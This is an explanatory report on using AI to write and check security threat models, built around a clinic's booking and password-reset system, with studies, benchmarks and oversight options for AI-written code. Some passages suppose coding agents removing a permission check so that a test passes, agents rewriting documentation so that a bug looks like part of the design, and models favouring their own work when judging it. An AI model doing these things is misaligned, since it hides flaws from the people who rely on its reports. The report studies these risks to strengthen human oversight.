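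| Entry in the AI's list | Problem | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| A patient changes the number in a web address and sees someone else's results | None | Accepts it |
| An attacker reads reminders from the message queue | Not true, because there is no message queue | Deletes it and goes back to the description |
| A thief carries the database server out of the building | Not relevant, because the clinic rents its servers from a cloud company | Drops it and records the reason |
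| An attacker impersonates a patient | Not specific | Asks how, and through which part of the clinic |

The last entry is vague but worth keeping, because asking how someone could impersonate a patient might lead the reviewer to the password reset, and no other entry in this list would.

In their 2025 talk on the usefulness of AI-written threat descriptions, Verreydt and colleagues also call for specificity. They argue that precision and recall don't show whether a description is useful to the reader. They propose that a useful description should be actionable (it pinpoints the design flaw and proposes a remedy), motivated (it explains why the threat matters), and fitted to the system in question.

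Their examples come from a face recognition system, which stores each face as a list of numbers called a feature vector. ChatGPT warned that malware could extract the stored vectors, and recommended encrypting them in a protected part of the device. STRIDE GPT explained that a thief could use them to identify the user or train a model to fool the system. Other entries were much weaker. ChatGPT warned that attackers might try one feature vector after another and recommended limiting the number of attempts, which is standard advice about passwords. STRIDE GPT listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a safeguard. Verreydt and colleagues call this "mindlessly repeating common security knowledge".

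A description can have all three qualities and still be false. For example, an entry might say that a thief could steal patients' test results from the SMS provider. It might explain the harm, propose encryption and mention the clinic's own supplier, but be wrong because the provider never receives test results. So the reviewer has to check separately whether each entry is true, and a well-written entry may need more checking because it is more convincing.

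A better prompt can reduce the number of generic entries. Batista (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, gave models step-by-step instructions and examples of generic threats to avoid. This combination worked best in most STRIDE categories for the one application in the study. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, both from early 2025.

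### Why missing threats are hardest to see

Missing threats are harder to catch than false ones. Someone who knows the clinic can read a false entry and object to it, but can notice a missing threat only by thinking of it independently, which is the work the clinic hoped to avoid. It is also unclear when to stop looking. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) observes that threat analysis has no definition of "done", so practitioners keep going back over the material to reassure themselves that they haven't overlooked anything.

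In ThreatForest's review stage, Leo and colleagues have the tool ask the reviewer whether each threat makes sense, whether its priority is right, whether it is a false alarm and whether anything is missing. The reviewer can answer the first three questions by reading the entry, but the entry is little help with the fourth.

The reviewer therefore needs other starting points. One is to write down the worst outcomes, such as a stranger reading a patient's test results, before reading the AI's list, and then ask each office how they could happen. Complaints and past incidents may reveal weaknesses that no diagram shows. People who do manual work, such as the support agents and the staff who post the letters, can describe what they do when the normal procedure fails.

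If the reviewer finds the password reset threat this way, the next step depends on whether the description given to the AI included the relevant facts. If it didn't, the clinic can add them and run the tool again. If it did, the AI failed to connect them and has probably missed other threats of the same kind, so adding this one by hand would not make the list safe to rely on.

### Whether diagrams and AI advice help reviewers

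Mbaka and Tuma tested whether a data flow diagram or advice from a language model helps people tell real threats from false ones. In their pilot, 41 master's students judged threats to two common tasks, updating code on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Each task came with five real threats and five false ones. Some students got the diagram, some could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for advice, some got both and some got neither.

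The last column below adds the real threats that students accepted to the bogus ones they rejected.

| Extra material | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct decisions, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| AI advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with AI advice accepted more real threats but also more bogus ones. The advice seems to have made them more willing to accept threats without making them much better at telling which were real. Students with both the advice and the diagram scored barely above 10, the average expected from random guessing. But each group had only about ten people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

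All 21 students who could consult GPT-3.5 Turbo took the first advice it gave, and only two of them had hands-on security experience. The model was already old in 2024. A newer one would probably give better advice, but people who accept the first answer would still accept its mistakes.

The verdict on a threat can also depend on a setting. In one of the bogus threats, an attacker with no account submits code to the GitHub repository. Mbaka and Tuma call this bogus because GitHub lets owners switch on rules that protect the main versions of their code. A reviewer who follows that explanation still has to find out whether this repository's owner has switched them on.

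The diagram alone did not help. Students without one accepted slightly more real threats, though Mbaka and Tuma do not consider the difference important. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a larger experiment, reported in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*. They asked 98 students in two countries to judge a mixture of real and fabricated threats. Students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, thought the data flow diagram was useful, but it made no significant difference.

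Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat the pilot with practitioners. *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep Dive* (Mbaka, 2025) summarises a later experiment with four groups, under the title "Less is more". Extra material did not help, and neither did adding more of it. Diagrams and language models were equally useful. The summary does not state who took part, and Mbaka lists the use of students in most of this research as a limitation, so the results may not hold for professionals.

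In all these experiments, people judged threats that somebody had already written down. A diagram might still help a reviewer find missing threats, for instance by showing a connection that no entry mentions.

### Asking another model to check

A team with 40 threats to check may want a second model to help. How well AI judges agree with people seems to depend on what the judges have to compare the work with. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how AI agents respond to break-ins. Three AI judges graded the agents' work against a fixed rubric, and a security expert graded a sample without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's and the judges' grades had a weighted kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

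*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) had o3 choose the better of two answers to questions that security experts had written. o3 agreed with human experts 80% of the time when given only the answers, and over 90% when also given reference documents that experts had selected. Neither study involved threat models, but the clinic could likewise give a judge the phone script and the letter template along with the threat list, so that the judge could check whether an entry contradicts them.

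Judging completeness is harder, because the judge needs a list of what should be there. Batista built a tool that uses a language model to compare each STRIDE category of an AI's threat model with a reference Batista wrote. The model scores each category from 1 to 5 for consistency, plausibility, and coverage of the targets, weaknesses and attack methods. No combination of model and prompt came close to the reference in every category. Comparing threat models with a reference is a reasonable way to choose between tools, but it can't help the clinic check a new threat model, since a clinic with a good reference would not need the AI's. Without a reference, a judge that works from the same description as the AI, as ThreatForest's panel did, can't detect that the description omits a phone desk.

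### Code that looks risky but is safe

An AI checker also has to recognise when something already blocks an attack. Amazon's Deception Benchmark tests this for code, and AWS's *The state of AI for security* (2026) reports the results for 12 models. In some samples, a database query looks open to SQL injection, but the code contains the usual fix. Models had to classify each sample as vulnerable or safe in a single pass, and half the samples were vulnerable.

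AWS used one prompt to ask directly for a verdict and another to ask for proof of an exploit. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Prompt | Safe code flagged as vulnerable | Vulnerable code called safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct | 41.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 92.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proof of exploit | 58.6% | 23.1% |
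| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 81.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% |

No model kept both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum for practical use. Asking for proof reduced false alarms but made every model miss more real vulnerabilities. Threat models could involve a similar trade-off. If the clinic told a checker to delete every threat without a complete attack path, the list would get shorter, but it might lose a real threat because the AI couldn't work out one step.

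These error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary code, because AWS discarded samples that leading models easily got right. AWS gave the models no tools and only one attempt, and it did not test GPT-6 Astra. AWS doubts that extra attempts would solve the problem, because no test can confirm that code is safe.

The benchmark measures judgments about code, not design. The samples closest to design are a set of 2,707 in which the answer depends on the code's surroundings. The same code may be vulnerable in one deployment and safe in another, where a network rule blocks the attack. Models did worse on these samples because they flagged the code and ignored the rule next to it. A reviewer of a threat model makes a similar judgment when a protection described in one document blocks a threat to a component described in another. Whether models are equally bad at this with design documents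 is unknown, but the result is a reason to check entries that mention no existing protections.

### Running the tool again

The same tool can produce different lists from the same input. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran each model three times on the same code, and no model gave consistent results across all three runs, though Gemini came close. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers who rescanned unchanged code and got different numbers of findings.

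*Agentic Security* explains why making the model's choices less random doesn't cure this. An agent makes many small decisions during a run, such as which file to open next. If each decision has at most probability *k* of coming out the same way twice, and there are *L* decisions, then

```
P(two runs agree on every decision) <= k^L
```

With *k* = 0.99, two runs would match throughout at most 13% of the time if each involved 200 decisions, and at most 82% of the time if each involved 20. The paper therefore recommends leaving fewer decisions to the model, for example by sorting files with a fixed rule. In threat modeling, a program can go through the STRIDE table and give the model one line at a time. Consistent results can still be poor, since a tool may miss the password reset on every run.

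Repeated runs can find more threats. Adamov and colleagues ran ThreMoLIA three times for each set of inputs and combined the results, so a team that runs such a tool once may get lower coverage than the paper reports. Agreement between runs does not prove that little is missing, although biologists use a similar idea to estimate how many fish are in a pond. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many turn up in a second. The larger the overlap, the fewer fish they have missed.

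ThreMoLIA's results on the banking application show why this can mislead. Its two lists with documentation covered 54 and 52 of the known vulnerabilities, with 48 on both:

```
estimated total:  54 x 52 / 48 = 58.5
actual total:     63
```

The merged list covered 58 vulnerabilities, so by this estimate at most one was missing, but five actually were. The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, but GPT-5 wrote both and would tend to miss the same things each time.

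### A test with planted flaws

The clinic can measure omissions directly by planting flaws. A tester who won't take part in the review adds design flaws to a copy of the clinic's documents and keeps a private list of them. The AI analyses the altered documents, and the tester counts how many of the planted flaws it found.

Suppose the tester plants ten. Six are generic and appear on common checklists, such as having no limit on login attempts or no encryption between the web application and the database. The other four are specific to the clinic:

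- Agents accept a date of birth, which the letters carry, as proof of identity.
- Reminders name the patient's specialist.
- A patient can hold any number of slots without confirming them.
- Agents who leave keep their console accounts until the next yearly audit.

The AI lists 40 threats. Reviewers accept 28 as real, so precision is 28/40, or 70%. The list includes all six generic flaws but only one of the specific ones, the reminders.

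| Planted flaws | Number | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Specific to the clinic | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| All | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Precision and recall are both 70%, but the AI missed three of the four flaws that required reasoning about this particular design, and a free checklist could have supplied the six generic ones. The overall recall also depends on the mix of flaws the tester chose. With two generic flaws and eight specific ones, an AI that found each kind at the same rate as before would have a recall of 40%. The tester should therefore report the two groups separately.

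Four specific flaws are also too few to measure the AI's ability precisely. If it finds one of the four, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run detection rate runs from under 1% to about 80%. If it finds five of twenty, the interval narrows to between about 9% and 49%. The clinic could reach twenty flaws by testing the AI on several systems.

The tester can also plant decoys. For example, one document could state that agents read temporary passwords out over the phone, while another explains that a password works only after the patient enters a code from their own phone. An AI that reports the first fact as a flaw has overlooked the second. The tester can also add a few made-up threats to the finished list, as Mbaka and Tuma did. If the reviewers accept those, their approval of the other entries is weak evidence that those entries are true.

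### Signs of failure

Even without a test, a reviewer can look for signs that something has gone wrong:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Most entries would fit a restaurant as well as a clinic | The model repeated general knowledge instead of analysing this system |
| An entry names a component that doesn't exist | The description is wrong, or the model invented a detail |
| No threat involves staff, letters, phone calls or booking rules | The description covers only the software |
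| A component has no threats, and no explanation | The tool skipped it |
| An entry describes a safeguard instead of an attack | The model filled in the format without working out what an attacker would do |
| An entry ignores a protection that the documents describe | The model considered the component in isolation |
| The threat model states no assumptions or open questions | The model guessed at facts it should have asked about |

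Programs can make some of these checks. For example, ThreatForest lowers its estimate of an attack's chance of success when a step relies on technology that the system description doesn't mention. A person needs no security training to notice that the list has nothing about phone calls or letters, and a support agent might notice it sooner than a security expert would.

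## Oversight when AI writes the software it must secure

Checking one threat model thoroughly takes a person hours. At some companies, AI now writes code so fast that people have little time to read it, and related models may also design the system and review the result. A design weakness that no person chose can then reach the finished product.

### How much code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which covers the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the figure at over 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimated that AI wrote roughly 80% of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now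 writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

Google reported that AI generated 75% of its new code in April, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving what the AI wrote. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey in which technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, and notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

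These shares depend on what a company counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90% claim partly for this reason, and added that even if the figure were true, engineers' productivity would rise less than it suggests. For oversight, the amount of code matters more than the share. Anthropic's prospectus states that engineers averaged more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's earlier essay gave a figure of eight times for a typical engineer in the second quarter. Some of that jump may come from measuring the average instead of the typical engineer, since a few engineers who run many agents can raise the average.

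Lines of code are also a crude measure, as Anthropic acknowledges. But if engineers spent as long reading code as they did in 2024, they would now spend one minute on an amount of code that used to get 45. The essay warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

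Anthropic has responded by having Claude review every proposed change. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot site. That is a gain, since human engineers had missed those bugs, but the test doesn't measure how many design flaws the reviewer would catch.

People also have to spend time directing the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

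### Design decisions inside generated code

Suppose the manager of the clinic asks a coding agent for a way to help patients who are locked out. The request is one sentence, and the code has to settle everything that the sentence leaves open:

```
request:  "Let support agents help patients who forgot their password."

settled in the generated code:
  proof of identity       name and date of birth
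  who can reset           anyone signed in to the support console
  temporary password      appears on the agent's screen, works for 7 days
  notice to the patient   none
```

Each of these is a design decision, but the clinic has no design document that records them. A reviewer who asked for one would get only the manager's sentence. The reviewer could work out the four decisions from the code, but not the reasons for them, and the manager may not know that there was anything to decide.

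Human programmers also make decisions they don't record, but they can often explain them later and may ask a colleague before choosing. An agent could list the decisions that a request left open, and a team could refuse code that comes without such a list. The list would still omit any decision the agent treated as obvious, which might include using a date of birth as proof of identity.

The problem is worst in "vibe coding", where people describe what they want and accept the code without close inspection. *VibeGuard* (2026) points out that they also leave build scripts, packaging rules and deployment files to the AI. In a leak from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the application code was correct and the weakness was entirely in the configuration that packaged it for release, so someone who reviewed only the application code would not have found it.

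Many of the people who now build software this way are not engineers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that over a quarter of the work business-department staff did with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was engineering or coding. If the clinic's manager builds the support console alone, the project may never reach anyone who would ask "What can go wrong?"

A more disciplined approach is to have agents document their work. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a small team at OpenAI built without writing any code by hand. Starting with GPT-5, agents produced about a million lines in five months. They also wrote the tests, documentation and history of design decisions. Agents did nearly all of the code review, and human review was optional.

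The team learned that agents can't use knowledge in chat threads or people's heads, so it moved as much as possible into the repository, which gives a threat modeling tool plenty to read. But the same agents maintain the code and the documents. One regularly looks for documentation that doesn't match the code's behaviour and proposes corrections to the documentation.

Updating a document to match the code helps when the document is out of date, but it could also hide a bug. Suppose the clinic's documents state that patients see only their own results, and one page doesn't enforce this. An agent that takes the code as correct might remove the statement or add an exception for that page. The documents would then present the bug as part of the design.

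People on the team still set the overall architecture. Code in each part of the product must fit into fixed layers, and conventional programs written by the agents reject any change that connects the layers in a forbidden direction. Rules like these could ensure that all forty of the clinic's pages use one shared permission check, but they can't establish whether a date of birth is good proof of identity. Lopopolo acknowledges that the team doesn't know how well the architecture of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over several years.

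### Security problems in what AI builds

*Compared to What?* presents GenIaC-SecBench, a 2026 benchmark that compares infrastructure as code written by AI and by people. Twelve model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given 100 deployment tasks. Three conventional scanners checked 1,196 AI-written files and 634 human-written ones for insecure settings.

The benchmark compares findings per resource, where a resource is one declared item, such as a server or a storage folder. Small files have more findings per resource whoever writes them, so the benchmark compares files of similar size. In this comparison, every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human-written files.

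| Resources in the file | AI findings per resource, as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| About 20 or more | 1.4, not statistically significant |

The headline figure of three to four times is higher than the figure in every row except the first, so files with a single resource must account for much of it. If an AI wrote all the clinic's infrastructure in one large file, the gap might be fairly small. But teams often add to a system a few lines at a time, and reviewers are least likely to study a five-line file carefully.

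The paper also corrected its description of the prompts, which its first version said described only what the infrastructure should do. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, examined the published data and found that most of the prompts also specified how secure it should be. By the paper's revised count, 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote login. A model that produced those insecure settings was following instructions rather than choosing them itself.

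Without those prompts, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate under both the paper's classification and Chauhan's. But very few prompts left security entirely to the model. For those, the ratio was 4.0 under one classification and 2.5 under the other, so the benchmark can't establish how insecure the models' own choices are.

The comparison with people is also limited because the human files were written for different tasks, and some are teaching examples. The scanners flagged departures from their own rules, and nobody tested whether an attacker could exploit them. The results are good evidence that these models wrote more flagged settings than people did, but not that their systems are three or four times easier to attack. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

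Some of the findings concern design as well as code. Apart from a large unsorted group, the two largest categories were networking and identity and access management. These cover who can reach each part of a system and what they may do there. The scanners flag an open port whether it was a mistake or part of the design.

Studies of whole applications find similar weaknesses. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the deployed applications it examined. Web applications written by people have vulnerabilities too, so this figure doesn't by itself show that AI does worse. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were critical or high in severity. The vulnerabilities were concentrated in broken access control, injection and authentication failures, and access control and authentication are areas where design decisions matter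 most.

The same paper traces the vulnerabilities to defects in the agents' memory, objectives and knowledge. At the clinic, an agent with a memory defect might learn early that patients may see only their own results, then forget the rule by the thirty-first page. An agent with a defective objective might remove a permission check because the check made a test fail. One that lacked knowledge might not realise that a date of birth is a poor secret.

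These problems need different remedies. The most effective measures in the study were a security-hardened harness, which is the software around a model that controls its tools and checks its work, and prompts that asked for software ready for real use. A harness could make the agent reread the permission rule before writing each page, but it could not supply a fact that nobody at the clinic had recorded, such as what the letters contain.

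### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A team that can't read all this code may ask a second AI to review it. How much that helps depends on whether the second reviewer misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose a system has 100 design flaws, and each of two reviewers misses 30 of them when working alone. The number that both miss is:

```
missed by both  =  flaws  x  share the first misses
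                          x  share of those that the second also misses

independent:       100 x 0.30 x 0.30  =   9
related:           100 x 0.30 x 0.80  =  24
```

If two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws, the first will leave 30 out of 100 for the second to find. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 30% of those, and 9 remain. If the reviewers are closely related models, the second might miss 80% of them, and 24 would remain.

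| | Independent reviewers | Related reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the flaw | 49 | 64 |
| Only the first finds it | 21 | 6 |
| Only the second finds it | 21 | 6 |
| Both miss it | 9 | 24 |

Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the difference, because all of them find 70 flaws. A worse reviewer that misses different flaws from the AI can be more useful than a better one that misses the same flaws. A support agent who missed half of all flaws, independently of the AI, would leave only 15 of the 100 undetected.

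Related reviewers also make a team overconfident. If the team used capture-recapture, the method biologists use to count fish in a pond, it would estimate the total as 70 × 70 / 64, or about 77 flaws. The two reviewers found 76 between them, so the team would conclude that they missed about one flaw, when they actually missed 24.

The 80% in this example is invented, but the two threat lists that GPT-5 wrote for Adamov and colleagues' banking application allow a rough comparison. The second list missed 17% of all the known vulnerabilities, but it missed 56% (five of nine) of those that the first list had missed. The numbers are small, but the second list clearly did worse on the vulnerabilities that the team most needed it to catch.

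*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, found the same pattern in a more general comparison of the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Switching to another company's model should therefore help less than a team might hope.

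People share blind spots too. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately, then ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than independent mistakes would explain. Two security experts with the same training may likewise both miss the clinic's letters, while someone from the office that sends them might notice.

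A model may also rate its own work too highly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this in 2024 with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models tended to rate their own summaries higher than summaries that people considered equally good. Training a model to recognise its own writing better made it favour that writing more. These are old models, and the bias doesn't appear in every comparison. ThreatForest, for example, tended to get lower scores from related judges than from an unrelated one.

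Design review would have another problem even if the models had no such bias. Suppose one agent designs the clinic's password reset, a second writes the code and a third reviews it. The reviewer compares the code with the design, finds that both require a matching date of birth, and approves. It has done its job correctly, but to find the flaw it would have to question the design itself, using facts that the first agent may never have had.

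There is only weak evidence that AI can judge architecture well enough to do this. In *Compared to What?*, an AI judge and three cloud security practitioners rated the benchmark's task descriptions. The judge agreed with the practitioners' consensus in 94.4% of cases about made-up details, but in only 27.8% about whether the architecture was coherent. The practitioners also disagreed with each other about coherence, so an unclear question may explain part of the judge's low agreement.

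A team can make a second AI review more independent by using a model from another company, since different models contributed different ideas in the cyber range study by Takaronis and colleagues. The team could also withhold the first threat list and the design agent's explanations, and have the reviewer start from bad outcomes instead of components. For example, the reviewer of the clinic's system might receive the support desk's phone script and the question "How could a stranger read a patient's results?"

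### What people should still decide

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) identifies the central risk as AI agents' growing authority combined with limited oversight of their actions. It also finds that most existing defences and benchmarks still assume an assistant that only makes suggestions. A person reviews an assistant's suggested code before it is used, but when an agent can write, approve and release its own changes, the team has to decide which steps a person must review.

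A person could approve every threat model. This would make it clear who is responsible and give someone who knows the clinic a chance to notice that a list omits phone calls. The time required depends on the number of changes. The OpenAI team merged an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. If each came with a threat model that took half an hour to check, each engineer would spend an hour and three quarters a day reviewing, or 17.5 hours at ten times the volume.

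Long before that point, people would start approving threat models without reading them properly, and might trust the AI as readily as the students in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot did. A team could save time by requiring approval only when a change affects the design, for example by adding a connection to an outside company. Lopopolo describes agents that call in a person only when a task requires judgment. But a conventional program should apply the approval rule wherever possible, because an agent that sees nothing unusual about the password reset won't call anyone.

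A second option is for people to own only the assumptions and the acceptable risk, and leave the rest to AI. At the clinic, this might take up a single page:

```
People other than the patient may open our letters.
Support agents can't recognise patients by voice.
We do not control who works for the SMS provider.
We accept up to five wrongly locked-out patients a month.
We do not accept any reset based only on facts that others could know.
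```

This uses people's time on matters that only they can settle, and the page stays short however much code the agents write. The support staff and the letters office would also find it easier to check than a list of 40 threats. The page works best if people write it before they see the AI's version, because an AI might write "support staff verify callers" and give the reader nothing to object to.

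The argument against this option is that a model can have the right facts and still miss the threat, as Claude Opus 4 did with the returned letters. Managers also can't sensibly accept a risk that the AI hasn't told them about. The last line of the list above rules out the reset flaw only because somebody had already thought of that kind of attack.

A third option is to let AI do the work and have people audit a random sample. This scales well, and a team can increase the sample if the audits find many problems. But sampling is much better at finding mistakes that recur than mistakes that happen once. If people audit 5% of changes, the chance that they examine at least one of *n* changes with the same flaw is:

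```
1 - 0.95^n

n = 1:     5%
n = 20:   64%
n = 60:   95%
```

A random audit would probably catch an agent that repeatedly forgets permission checks. But the clinic has only one password reset procedure, so the audit would probably miss a flaw there, and patients would be at risk until someone looked. The team could avoid this by always auditing changes to login, permissions and outside connections, and sampling the rest.

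All three options need people who can still recognise a bad design, and people may lose that ability if AI does most of the work. One employee quoted in Anthropic's essay hadn't written any code in about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only two people's accounts, but medicine provides some evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). In procedures without AI, the doctors' detection rate for a kind of precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the fall.

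A threat model can't be tested against a precise specification, so the main way to check one is to use the same skill needed to write one. That makes the skill riskier to lose than some older ones. Few programmers can still write the low-level instructions that compilers produce, but software is no worse for it, because programmers can test whether a compiler has followed its specification.

The most promising arrangement combines parts of these options. People would write the assumptions, a fixed rule would send sensitive changes to a person, and people would threat model a few systems themselves each year before seeing the AI's list. This manual work would keep reviewers in practice and let them measure how many flaws the AI misses. It is also the most independent check available, because no model has influenced it. No study has yet compared this arrangement with the simpler ones.

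According to Europa Press, Anthropic does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company also warns that it might not identify a sharp acceleration in development until after it has happened, because its measurements lag behind events. A software team that relies on yearly audits could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

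### What the law requires

Some organisations have less freedom to choose, because the law makes a named company responsible for analysing its product's risks. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. To sell one, manufacturers must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they have processes to keep the device secure, a plan for handling vulnerabilities found later and a list of its software components.

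The FDA's guidance on preparing these submissions recommends that manufacturers include a threat model covering the whole system around the device, from the supply chain to disposal. It also recommends that they state their assumptions about where people will use the device. For example, the FDA advises them to assume that hospital networks are hostile and that an attacker can alter, drop or replay messages. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer who leaves out the threat model has to satisfy the FDA in some other way.

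The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to most hardware and software products sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own rules. The Act generally would not cover a booking website that a clinic built only for its own patients, but it would cover a booking app that a company sold to clinics.

Article 13 requires the manufacturer to assess the product's cybersecurity risks and apply the results at every stage from planning and design to maintenance. The assessment must consider the product's intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable use and conditions of use. The Act lets the manufacturer choose the method, so threat modeling is one way to comply. The manufacturer must keep the assessment in the product's technical documentation and, if a security requirement doesn't apply, explain why.

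Since September 11, 2026, the regulation has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The risk assessment and most other duties apply from December 11, 2027. Breaking the main duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Neither law prevents a manufacturer from having AI draft the analysis, but the manufacturer remains responsible for it. The European duty to consider foreseeable use is hard to meet from code alone. A company that sold the clinic's support console could foresee that staff would ask callers for their date of birth, because the console requires it.

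The manufacturer has to update the European assessment as appropriate while it supports the product. A team whose agents merge dozens of changes a day therefore has to decide which ones should trigger an update. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the manufacturer needs its own rule and a person who can defend it to a regulator.
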